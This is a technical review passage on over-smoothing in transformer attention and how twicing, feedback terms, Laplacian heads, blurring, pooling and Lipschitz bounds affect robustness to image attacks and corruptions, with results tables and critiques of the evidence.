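Twicing is an old method from statistics for recovering detail that a smoother has removed. Abdullaev and Nguyen apply it to attention. The layer averages the values to get $AV$, subtracts this from $V$ to find what averaging removed, averages that residue with the same weights, and adds the result back:

$$AV + A(V - AV) = (2A - A^2)\,V$$

The method adds no parameters. It reuses the product $AV$, so DeiT-Tiny needs only about 6% more arithmetic per picture.

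The filter $2A - A^2$ is the $a = 2$ case of the family $aA + (1-a)A^2$, which changes each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $A$ to $a\mu + (1-a)\mu^2$. Setting $a = 1$ gives ordinary attention, and larger values of $a$ keep more of every pattern of differences. If the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, then 2 is the largest value of $a$ that keeps all the new eigenvalues in that range.

Abdullaev and Nguyen measure the benefit of twicing by the area under the curve of retained strength against eigenvalue. For twelve layers, the area is $1/13 \approx 0.077$ with ordinary attention and 0.248 with twicing. As the number of layers $n$ increases, the area shrinks like $1/n$ for ordinary attention and only like $1/\sqrt n$ for twicing.

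Abdullaev and Nguyen's argument for robustness is less convincing. In statistics, twicing reduces the bias, or systematic error, that averaging introduces by flattening peaks and filling valleys. It also makes an estimate less dependent on its bandwidth, the width of the neighbourhood it averages over. They infer that attention becomes more resilient to attacks. But an attack changes the data rather than the bandwidth, which is a setting of the method. Reducing bias also usually lets through more noise. For a one-dimensional Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth, twicing raises the variance due to independent noise by about 44%.

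### What each filter keeps over twelve layers

The next table shows how much of a pattern of differences survives twelve identical layers. The calculation leaves out the residual connection and sets the value matrix to the identity. AttnScale has a gain of $1+\omega = 1.1$, and the feedback column uses NeuTRENO's formula with $\lambda = 0.8$.

| Attention eigenvalue | Ordinary attention | Twicing | AttnScale | Feedback |
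|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89% | 99.9% | 278% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 3% | 0.08% | 62% |
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 48% |

All three remedies keep 89% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9, but their effects on other patterns differ widely. Twicing preserves the patterns that attention weakens slowly and removes the rest. Feedback keeps about half of a pattern even when attention alone would erase it at once. AttnScale almost triples the pattern that fades most slowly under attention, because $1.1 \times 0.99$ is greater than one. These filters affect useful detail and a disturbance with the same pattern equally, so the percentages apply to both.

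The earlier four-token example shows why this can help or hurt. Each layer of ordinary attention halves every token's distance from the mean, whereas twicing keeps 75% of it. After six layers of twicing, fooling the classifier that reads 7 requires changing its token by 2.7, compared with 2.1 under ordinary attention. But the classifier that reads 3 becomes easier to fool, requiring a change of 3.4 instead of 5.7, because the mean was better evidence for its answer.

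Twicing's gain stays at or below one when the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1. The symmetric similarities in Abdullaev and Nguyen's derivation meet this condition, but a trained attention matrix can also have negative or complex eigenvalues. Suppose two tokens each put weight 0.25 on themselves and 0.75 on the other, which gives an eigenvalue of $-0.5$. Twicing turns it into $2(-0.5) - 0.25 = -1.25$. The tokens $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ become $(-0.5, 4.5)$ and $(4.5, -0.5)$, so the gap in each coordinate grows from 4 to 5. Twicing is safer than an unlimited learned gain, but it does not guarantee that disturbances shrink.

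### Reshaped distances, graph filters and gates

When all keys have the same length, ordinary attention gives each token a weight that falls with the squared distance between query and key. *Elliptical Attention* lets some coordinates count more than others in this distance:

$$\sum_c m_c\,(q_c - k_c)^2$$

The weights $m_c$ depend on how much each coordinate of the values changes from one layer to the next. If $m = (2, 0.5)$, a difference in the second coordinate counts a quarter as much as an equal difference in the first. Noise in a coordinate with a low weight has less effect on the attention matrix, so the method targets the reweighting effect described earlier. The attention matrix is still a softmax matrix with positive entries, so Wang's theorem still applies.

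Graph-filter attention treats the tokens as nodes of a graph and $A$ as the weights of its connections. It combines several powers of the matrix, for example

$$w_0 I + w_1 A + w_2 A^2$$

Twicing is the special case with weights 0, 2 and $-1$ on the identity $I$, $A$ and $A^2$. Since $A^2$ smooths more than $A$, adding higher powers does not by itself preserve detail. An equal mix of $A$ and $A^2$ reduces an eigenvalue of 0.9 to 0.855, while twicing raises it to 0.99. A negative weight on $A^2$ or a positive weight on $I$ preserves detail. If the model learns these weights freely, the gain can exceed one, as with AttnScale.

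Gated attention multiplies each token's attention output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token itself:

$$y_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i)\odot\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A gate of 0.1 admits only a tenth of the average, and the residual connection carries the token on nearly unchanged. For $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the gated layer gives $(4.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 4.3)$, compared with $(7,1)$ and $(1,7)$ without the gate. The tokens stay more distinct, and less of a disturbance in one token reaches the others.

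But the gate also reacts to the input. At a gate value of 0.1, raising the gate's score by 0.2 changes the output by about 1.8% of the average. If the average is 4, this change is 0.07, which is more than the 0.04 that the gate would let through from a disturbance of 0.4 in the average itself. Whether gating makes a model more robust therefore depends on how steady the gate is, which can't be judged from better clean accuracy or weaker attention sinks.

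### Accuracy under attack

Abdullaev and Nguyen attacked versions of DeiT-Tiny that used twicing or NeuTRENO. They also attacked a version of FAN that used twicing. FAN is an image classifier that Zhou and colleagues designed for robustness. In the PIDformer study, Nguyen and colleagues used DeiT-Tiny with smaller budgets for FGSM and PGD.

| Method and backbone | Attack | Budget | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, changed | Retained, standard | Retained, changed |
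|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twicing, DeiT-Tiny | FGSM | 4/255 | 29.88% | 32.28% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Twicing, DeiT-Tiny | PGD | 4/255 | 8.16% | 9.15% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Twicing, DeiT-Tiny | SPSA | 1/255 | 66.41% | 67.12% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Twicing, FAN | FGSM | 4/255 | 33.81% | 35.52% | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| Twicing, FAN | PGD | 4/255 | 11.91% | 12.80% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| Twicing, FAN | SPSA | 1/255 | 67.15% | 68.89% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
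| NeuTRENO, DeiT-Tiny | FGSM | 4/255 | 29.88% | 31.43% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| NeuTRENO, DeiT-Tiny | PGD | 4/255 | 8.16% | 8.85% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| NeuTRENO, DeiT-Tiny | SPSA | 1/255 | 66.41% | 66.98% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| PIDformer, DeiT-Tiny | FGSM | 3/255 | 33.64% | 38.52% | 46.6% | 52.7% |
| PIDformer, DeiT-Tiny | PGD | 3/255 | 12.02% | 15.08% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| PIDformer, DeiT-Tiny | SPSA | 0.1 (unit not given) | 65.75% | 67.98% | 91.1% | 93.0% |

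Twicing also raised the clean accuracy of DeiT-Tiny from 72.00% to 72.60% and that of FAN from 77.09% to 77.18%. PIDformer raised DeiT-Tiny's from 72.17% to 73.13%. Retained accuracy, which accounts for these gains, rose in every row, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain the changed models' higher accuracy on attacked pictures.

The modified models are still fragile in absolute terms. With twicing, DeiT-Tiny misclassifies nearly 91% of the images under PGD, compared with 92% without it. PIDformer has the largest gains, but the budgets differ, so the table can't show that it would beat twicing in the same test.

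PIDformer also gained about 1.5 points under a sparse attack, which changes only a few pixel values at a time, and 1.7 points under random noise. The standard model already kept 96% of its accuracy in both tests.

### Corruptions, unusual pictures and replaced words

A better classifier usually makes fewer errors on corrupted images too, so the table below compares the relative drop in clean error with the relative drop in mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. The changes on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are in percentage points of accuracy.

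| Method and backbone | Corruption error | Drop in corruption error | Drop in clean error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twicing, DeiT-Tiny | 72.21 → 70.33 | 2.6% | 2.1% | +0.69 | +0.52 |
| NeuTRENO, DeiT-Tiny | 72.21 → 70.51 | 2.4% | 1.6% | +1.39 | −0.57 |
| Twicing, FAN | 60.71 → 60.48 | 0.4% | 0.4% | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| PIDformer, DeiT-Tiny | 71.20 → 68.41 | 3.9% | 3.4% | +1.92 | +2.06 |

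Twicing lowered DeiT-Tiny's error on all 15 kinds of corruption. But in all four comparisons the corruption error fell only slightly more than the clean error, or by about the same proportion. Most of the improvement may therefore come from better classification in general. On FAN, which already handles corruptions well, twicing made almost no difference.

The language test leads to a similar conclusion. When Abdullaev and Nguyen replaced words with "AAA", the twicing model's perplexity rose by 17.8, from 36.69 to 54.46, while the standard model's rose by 17.7. Twicing did not reduce the damage, and it kept a small lead because it started from a better score.

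Twicing did slightly better in the same test on models with linear attention, a variant that replaces the softmax and needs less compute. Perplexity rose by 30.9 (75%) for the standard version and 29.8 (73%) for the twicing version. Together, the two tests provide little evidence that twicing protects language models from replaced words.

### How much weight the results can bear

Two networks with the same design can differ in accuracy just because their training began from different random weights. A reliable comparison therefore requires training each version several times and reporting the spread. The tables for twicing and PIDformer give a single figure for each model, without error bars.

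The baselines give a rough idea of the variation. Both studies train DeiT-Tiny on ImageNet and test it on the same corrupted pictures, but the standard models' corruption errors are 72.21 and 71.20. This one-point difference is more than half the gain from twicing and about a third of the gain from PIDformer. Different training or test code could also contribute to the gap.

NeuTRENO's clean accuracy also differs between papers. Its designers report 73.01%, while Abdullaev and Nguyen report 72.44%. Twicing is slightly more accurate in their comparison, at 72.60%, but the designers' figure would put NeuTRENO ahead.

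Sampling error in the test set is a smaller problem for the attack results. With 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 8% is about 0.12 points, so a one-point gain under PGD is unlikely to come from sampling error alone. ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images, and the 0.69-point gain there is about 52 more correct answers.

Attack strength matters more. A weak attack misses many harmful changes, so a model can look robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Both studies use 20 steps of PGD and give a step size of 0.15 without a unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step is about ten times the twicing study's budget of 4/255, so the attack jumps between the limits of the allowed range and cannot search inside it. If the unit is 1/255, 20 steps can move a pixel by at most 3/255, which is all of PIDformer's budget but only three quarters of the twicing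 study's. A better-tuned attack might lower all the scores and change the gaps between them.

The results above include neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack, which is designed around the particular change to the model. A convincing test would include both, because an advantage under PGD alone can be misleading, as it was for Swin-S in Shao's experiments. For twicing, an adaptive attacker could compute gradients through ordinary attention and check whether the resulting images also fool the changed model. For PIDformer, the attacker could target the first layer's values, because every later layer receives them again.

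The studies also do not compare the new attention layer with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures. Such a comparison would show whether the layer adds protection to an established defence or only improves undefended models. Changes in training can have much larger effects, as sharpness-aware minimisation did in Shao's tests.

The models are also small. DeiT-Tiny has 5.7 million parameters, and the language models in the word-replacement test are about the same size. Abdullaev and Nguyen also trained a 21-million-parameter language model, and twicing lowered its perplexity from 26.17 to 25.65, but this was on clean text.

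The results do not come from independent groups either, since Tan M. Nguyen co-authored the papers on NeuTRENO, PIDformer, twicing and elliptical attention. Abdullaev and Nguyen's test of NeuTRENO is a useful second measurement, but it shares an author with the original study. Replication by another group would be stronger evidence, especially if that group tuned the standard model as carefully as the changed one. This matters most for PIDformer, which has four settings to choose for each task, whereas twicing has none.

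### Did less smoothing cause the gains?

The modified models smooth less. In the last layers of DeiT-Tiny, token similarity is just under 0.9 in the standard model and stays below 0.75 with twicing. By the earlier cosine formula, the part specific to each token is about a third as long as the shared part in the standard model and at least 58% as long with twicing. NeuTRENO and PIDformer also have lower token similarity than their baselines, especially in the later layers.

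But each change affects more than smoothing. PIDformer subtracts each token's current value, NeuTRENO gives every layer a direct path to the first one, and Twicing changes the size of the attention output relative to the residual connection. Any of these could alter the margin, make training easier, or make gradients less useful to an attacker. Retained accuracy rose more under one-step FGSM than under PGD, which is consistent with the last possibility but does not prove it.

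Abdullaev and Nguyen's tests with twicing in only some layers provide a partial check. The second column of the next table gives the results of the earlier twelve-layer calculation for a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9. The other columns give measured changes relative to the standard DeiT-Tiny, in percentage points except for the corruption error.

| Layers with twicing | Share of pattern kept | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Corruption error |
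|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–12 | 38% | +0.31 | +1.75 | +0.50 | −1.96 |
| 7–12 | 50% | +0.45 | +1.72 | +0.51 | −2.23 |
| 1–12 | 89% | +0.60 | +2.40 | +0.99 | −1.88 |

Changing only the last three layers gives almost three quarters of the FGSM gain and all of the corruption gain, although in this calculation it preserves little extra detail. If robustness came from detail preserved throughout the network, the gains should grow more steadily with the number of changed layers. The results fit better with an effect in the last layers, such as a change in how the classifier collects information from the patches. However, each row comes from a single model, so random variation could hide a steadier trend.

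Raising $a$ gradually from 0 to 2 in the family $aA + (1-a)A^2$ would allow a finer experiment. The layer smooths twice at $a = 0$, is ordinary attention at $a = 1$ and is twicing at $a = 2$. One could train several models at each setting, measure their token similarity and attack them with AutoAttack. If reduced smoothing causes the robustness, robust accuracy should rise with $a$ even among models with the same clean accuracy. If robust accuracy rises only as fast as clean accuracy, twicing is better described as a way to train a slightly better classifier.

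## Experiments with models that smooth more or have capped sensitivity

If lost detail made transformers fragile, models that smooth more should do worse on disturbed inputs. Researchers have added smoothing to several parts of transformers, often improving accuracy on clean inputs, but only some of them tested disturbed ones. Others have limited sensitivity by capping how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. This mathematically guarantees a limit on how much the model's output can change, but models with tighter limits tend to lose more accuracy.

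### Heads that subtract the average

Zhang and Papyan write the attention matrix as $P$ and replace it with $I - P$ in some of the heads. The new kind, a Laplacian head, gives each token its own value minus the weighted average that an ordinary head returns. If $W$ is the product of a head's value and output matrices, the layer adds one of these two terms to its input:

$$P\,\mathrm{Norm}(X)\,W \quad\text{(ordinary)} \qquad\qquad (I-P)\,\mathrm{Norm}(X)\,W \quad\text{(Laplacian)}$$

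A Laplacian head looks like a sharpener, because it discards what the tokens share and returns only their differences. But training can give $W$ a negative sign, and then the layer subtracts the differences from its input. Leaving out normalisation and setting $W = -sI$, we get

$$X - s(I-P)X = (1-s)X + sPX$$

For $s$ between 0 and 1, this moves every token part of the way towards its average. At $s = 1$, it is a full round of averaging with no residual connection. The next table shows the results of applying each kind of head to the earlier two-token example, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The example starts with a frequency ratio of 1.

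| Head | Sign of $W$ | Tokens after the layer | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | + | (7, 1), (1, 7) | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | − | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | infinite (no shared part) |
| Laplacian | + | (5, −1), (−1, 5) | 1.5 |
| Laplacian | − | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 0.5 |

The operation alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model smooths, as Dovonon's retrained models also showed. PIDformer's proportional term turns the attention output $AV$ into roughly $AV - 0.8V$, which is close to a Laplacian head with the sign reversed. Yet its tokens ended up less alike than its baseline's, while the tokens in Zhang and Papyan's image classifiers ended up more alike. PIDformer has other terms too, but the learned weights probably account for much of the difference.

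Zhang and Papyan trained ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 attention heads per layer, three times at each setting. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy.

| Laplacian heads per layer | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.45 ± 0.08% | 75.12 ± 0.46% |
| 3 | 82.73 ± 0.19% | 75.81 ± 0.14% |
| 6 | 82.70 ± 0.02% | 76.39 ± 0.26% |
| 9 | 82.47 ± 0.08% | 76.80 ± 0.39% |
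| 12 | 82.32 ± 0.07% | 77.04 ± 0.40% |

The ImageNet gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. Token similarity stayed low at every depth in the standard ImageNet model. With Laplacian heads it rose steeply in the deeper layers, and more so with more of them. Accuracy did not follow the same pattern, since it was highest with three heads and fell by 0.4 points between three and twelve. (Training for these ImageNet figures skipped layers at random with a probability of up to 40%. With less skipping, more Laplacian heads nearly always helped.)

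Language models also improved. Zhang and Papyan measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. With Laplacian heads throughout, the score fell from 0.8775 to 0.8741 (0.4%) at 135 million parameters, from 0.7624 to 0.7570 (0.7%) at 477 million, and from 0.6850 to 0.6790 (0.9%) at 1.45 billion.

### Why merging patches can help a classifier

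All the patches in a photograph of a dog share one label, so a classifier can merge patches of fur with patches of grass without losing information needed for the label, as long as the result still differs from that for a photograph of a cat. Zhang and Papyan checked this by splitting the variance of the final token vectors into three parts: differences between tokens of one image, between images of one class, and between classes. As they added Laplacian heads, the share of variance between tokens of one image fell sharply, while the share between classes grew.

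They relate this to neural collapse, a state in which the examples of each class gather around a common mean and the class means spread out evenly. They also cite a 2023 analysis of graph networks by Wu, Chen and colleagues, which distinguishes smoothing's useful denoising effect from its harmful mixing effect. In whole-image classification, merging the tokens of one image cannot mix two classes.

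It can in segmentation, where the model labels every part of the image separately. Zhang and Papyan trained, without labels, a smaller vision transformer with six heads per layer. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its vectors for each task. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

| Laplacian heads per layer | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
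|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.08 ± 0.18% | 30.27 ± 0.70 |
| 1 | 73.05 ± 0.27% | 31.05 ± 0.57 |
| 3 | 73.34 ± 0.20% | 32.11 ± 0.54 |
| 5 | 73.12 ± 0.13% | 31.83 ± 0.82 |
| 6 | 72.94 ± 0.09% | 30.04 ± 1.08 |

Segmentation was best when three of the six heads were Laplacian. The gain disappeared when all six were, although classification still beat the baseline. The smoothing in these models, and in the language models, has a looser meaning that need not rule out better segmentation. After subtracting the mean, Zhang and Papyan found that fewer directions held 99% or 99.9% of the remaining variance, but differences between tokens can concentrate in a few directions without vanishing. When they coloured each patch by its three strongest directions, the outlines of objects were clearer than in the baseline.

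Zhang and Papyan do not test attacked, corrupted or edited inputs. They report a higher "signal-to-noise ratio", but this is the length of the mean token divided by the spread around it (the inverse of the frequency ratio), so every difference between tokens counts as noise, including useful ones. Greater separation between classes might enlarge the margin, but averaging doesn't weaken a disturbance that all patches share.

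### Blurring the output of attention

In *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021) added smoothing to fix a sampling problem called aliasing. For example, a stripe pattern that repeats every 17 pixels looks like one that repeats every 272 pixels if we sample it only once every 16 pixels. Signal engineers prevent this by blurring a signal before sampling it. Aliasing can also arise in a vision transformer, because each coordinate of a token vector comes from one filter that acts once per patch.

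Qian and colleagues' module arranges the attention output on the image grid and blurs it. The blur is a mix of eight fixed filters, mostly Gaussian blurs of different shapes, and a small network sets the proportions based on the input. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of images, follows the blur. They tried the module in several places and measured clean ImageNet accuracy.

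| What the module blurs | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Patch vectors before the first layer | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Attention output, before the residual addition | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| The sum, after the residual addition | 78.1% | 79.8% |

Blurring the attention output is harmless because the residual connection still carries the unblurred tokens. When the filter is applied after the two are added, no path preserves the lost detail, and accuracy drops by 1.4 to 1.7 points. The effect also depends on which stages are blurred. In Swin-T, which has four stages, blurring only the first gave 82.0%, while blurring all four gave 80.6%, which is below the unmodified model. Batch normalisation contributed 0.3 points of the first-stage result, which was 81.7% with the filters alone.

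The robustness result is weak. On ImageNet-C, the module lowered Swin-T's mean corruption error from 60.7 to 59.8, a relative drop of 1.5%, while its clean error fell from 18.8% to 18.0%, a relative drop of 4.3%. So relative to its clean performance, the smoothed model handled corruptions no better than the original.

In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues tested whether a trained DeiT-Base retains information about slight blur in an image. They blurred 50,000 ImageNet images at five barely visible levels, ran the model on them, and trained a second network to identify the blur level from the model's internal feature maps. Early blocks contained some information about the blur, but at deeper blocks the second network's accuracy was about 20%, which is chance level. (They give the model 16 blocks, but the standard version has 12, so the exact depths are unclear.) This kind of fine detail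 seems to fade with depth, though a different probe might have found it. The fading could make the model more robust to mild blur, but it could equally remove detail that another task needs.

### Local averaging combined with more varied attention

*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) starts from an instability in attention. In the last layer of FAN, nearly all tokens attend to the same few tokens, and adding Gaussian noise to the image can completely change which ones, which is a large-scale case of the reweighting effect.

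Their method has two parts. The first, token-aware pooling, averages each token with its neighbours before attention. It computes several 3 by 3 averages over neighbours at different spacings, and a small network determines for each token how to mix them with the token's own vector. This reduces a noisy token's influence on the queries and keys.

The second part is a diversity loss, a training penalty on the cosine similarity between each token's attention weights and the average weights of all tokens. The penalty is largest when all tokens have the same attention weights, which would erase all differences between them in one step. The diversity loss therefore counteracts the smoothing that the pooling adds.

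Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately on FAN-B-Hybrid and compared them with plain local averaging. The last two columns give relative changes in error, so negative values are improvements.

| Change to FAN | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Change in clean error | Change in corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 46.1 | – | – |
| Plain 3 by 3 averaging | 83.6% | 45.6 | +1.9% | −1.1% |
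| Plain 5 by 5 averaging | 82.7% | 45.5 | +7.5% | −1.3% |
| Token-aware pooling | 84.3% | 44.9 | −2.5% | −2.6% |
| Diversity loss | 84.0% | 44.4 | −0.6% | −3.7% |
| Pooling and diversity loss | 84.3% | 43.7 | −2.5% | −5.2% |

The 2.4% improvement that Guo and colleagues report is a 2.4-point drop in mean corruption error, from 46.1 to 43.7, rather than a 2.4-point gain in accuracy. Plain averaging gives the clearest sign that smoothing can protect against corruptions, because it lowered corruption error even though it raised clean error. But the effect is small, and with the larger window the increase in clean error far outweighs it. Token-aware pooling lowered both errors, but corruption error fell only in proportion to clean error.

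The diversity loss contributed most of the extra robustness. It lowered the corruption error of RVT-B, another classifier designed for robustness, from 46.8 to 45.2 and left clean accuracy at 82.6%. The combined method's success is therefore poor evidence that smoothing improves robustness. It fits better with the idea that models are more robust when their attention does not depend on a few tokens that noise can displace.

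### Training a transformer under a fixed bound

A more direct approach is to limit the Lipschitz constant. Kim's team proved that standard attention has no finite constant over all inputs, so it has to be changed. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which every component has a known limit on its Lipschitz constant. They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), the typical size of its coordinates, and a change to the input by the largest RMS change in any token. They made four changes.

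- **Weights.** After every update, they limit how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose a matrix stretches three directions by 3, 1 and 0.5, and the cap is 1. Spectral normalisation divides everything by 3, which leaves 1, 0.33 and 0.17. An ideal spectral cap reduces only the first, leaving 1, 1 and 0.5. The versions in the study approximate this with polynomials.
- **Residual connections.** With $N$ connections, each one computes $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$ instead of $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$. If the block's constant is at most 1, so is that of the result. With the usual sum, the bound could double at every connection.
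- **Attention.** Scores are $q\cdot k/d$ instead of $q\cdot k/\sqrt d$, and the layer divides its output by 3 because queries, keys and values all respond to the input.
- **Normalisation.** They remove it, since it can greatly magnify a small change.

The optimiser Muon, unlike the more common AdamW, limits the size of its updates. If an update can add at most $\eta$ to a matrix's largest stretch and weight decay removes a fraction $\lambda\eta$ of it, the stretch cannot grow past $1/\lambda$. In 2,400 training runs on small models, Muon gave both lower loss and a smaller bound on sensitivity than AdamW.

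For attention, Newhouse and colleagues prove the bound

$$\max\big(1,\; \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)$$

where the norms are the largest RMS sizes of any value, query and key. At size 1 the bound is 1, and at size 10 it is 100. Without normalisation, nothing resets these sizes between layers, so the calculation has to assume the largest growth that the weights allow.

The table shows the results for models with 145 million parameters on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts exactly.

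| Model | Cap on weights | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (NanoGPT speedrun) | None | None | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| LipsFormer (earlier design) | None | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
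| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 has little more than half the standard model's accuracy, and its perplexity is nearly six times as high. The model that matches the standard one has a bound too loose to be meaningful, and it needed four times as much training text. Between these extremes, the bound predicts accuracy poorly. For example, LipsFormer has a looser bound than the soft-cap model but is much less accurate.

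Smoothing may explain part of the loss at the tightest bound. If queries and keys have an RMS size of at most 1, every score $q\cdot k/d$ lies between −1 and 1, so no token can receive more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the largest possible weight is then 0.7%. An attention head with this limit has to average the tokens almost equally and can't pick out one earlier word. The residual connections also limit how much the model can compute, since after 24 of them, 36% of the weight still lies on the original word vector.

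Capping sensitivity reduces performance far less in small models trained on easy text. A three-block transformer trained on Shakespeare's plays, one character at a time, reached a loss of 1.29 with its sensitivity bound below 2. A larger standard model reached 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been well tuned.

### How little the bounds guarantee for text

The bound of $10^{264}$ is almost useless as an estimate of the model's real sensitivity. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in a feed-forward part could stretch a vector about 227-fold. Even if this output is given a weight of 1/24 when added to the input, the sum could be ten times as long as the input, so twelve such parts alone allow growth of about $10^{12}$. The bound for attention then multiplies these hypothetical sizes together across layers. In practice, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000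 tokens was 160.

With a margin of 10, a bound of $10^{264}$ would guarantee a radius of $10^{-263}$, far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Even a bound of 10 is too loose to guarantee that replacing a word leaves the prediction unchanged. Newhouse and colleagues limit word vectors to an RMS size of 1, and two unrelated vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart, so replacing a word could change the output by up to 14. The 14 is an RMS over the scores of all possible next tokens, so a single token's score could change by much more.

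Their only attack test used small image networks without attention. Two networks, with sensitivity bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, each classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On 2,000 test images, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. Because the networks had about the same clean accuracy, this is better evidence that limiting sensitivity helps than if their clean accuracy had differed, although they were also trained with different optimisers.

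### Image classifiers with a guaranteed radius

Work on images has come closer to useful guarantees. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under any change up to a given radius. *LiST* (2026) explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under a real attack, because an attack may miss the worst change and a proof may fail for an image that is in fact robust. The certified radius comes from the ratio $m/K$ of margin to Lipschitz constant given earlier.

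In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the following results on ImageNet. They trained a separate model for each of the two radii. Each radius measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier convolutional designs.

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
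| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Zhang and Papyan's unmodified ViT-B, with 87 million parameters and no guarantee, classifies 81.45% of clean images correctly. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt scores 24 points lower with the small radius and 40 points lower with the large one.

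These radii are small next to the attacks in earlier tests. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attack that changes every value by 4/255 has a total size of 6.1. That is 43 times the smaller radius and six times the larger one. Changing every value by only 1/255 gives a total of 1.5, which is still larger than both radii. If we spread a change the size of the smaller radius, 36/255, evenly over the picture, each value moves by less than a tenth of one brightness step. The models may still resist attacks that the certificate doesn't cover.

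LipNeXt doesn't use attention, which Hu and colleagues say "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". It moves some channels one position up, down, left or right, and combines channels with matrices that preserve length. *LipShiFT* (2025) likewise replaces attention in a vision transformer with a shift. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a filter that acts on each channel separately preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can shift the image or flip its sign but can't average.

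Averaging leaves the Lipschitz constant at 1 but can shrink the margin, as in the four-token example. When the margin shrinks, the guaranteed radius shrinks too.

Preserving distances also allows very deep networks, though with diminishing returns. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.4% to 26.9% by increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers at a fixed width. With 128 layers, it was 26.8%.
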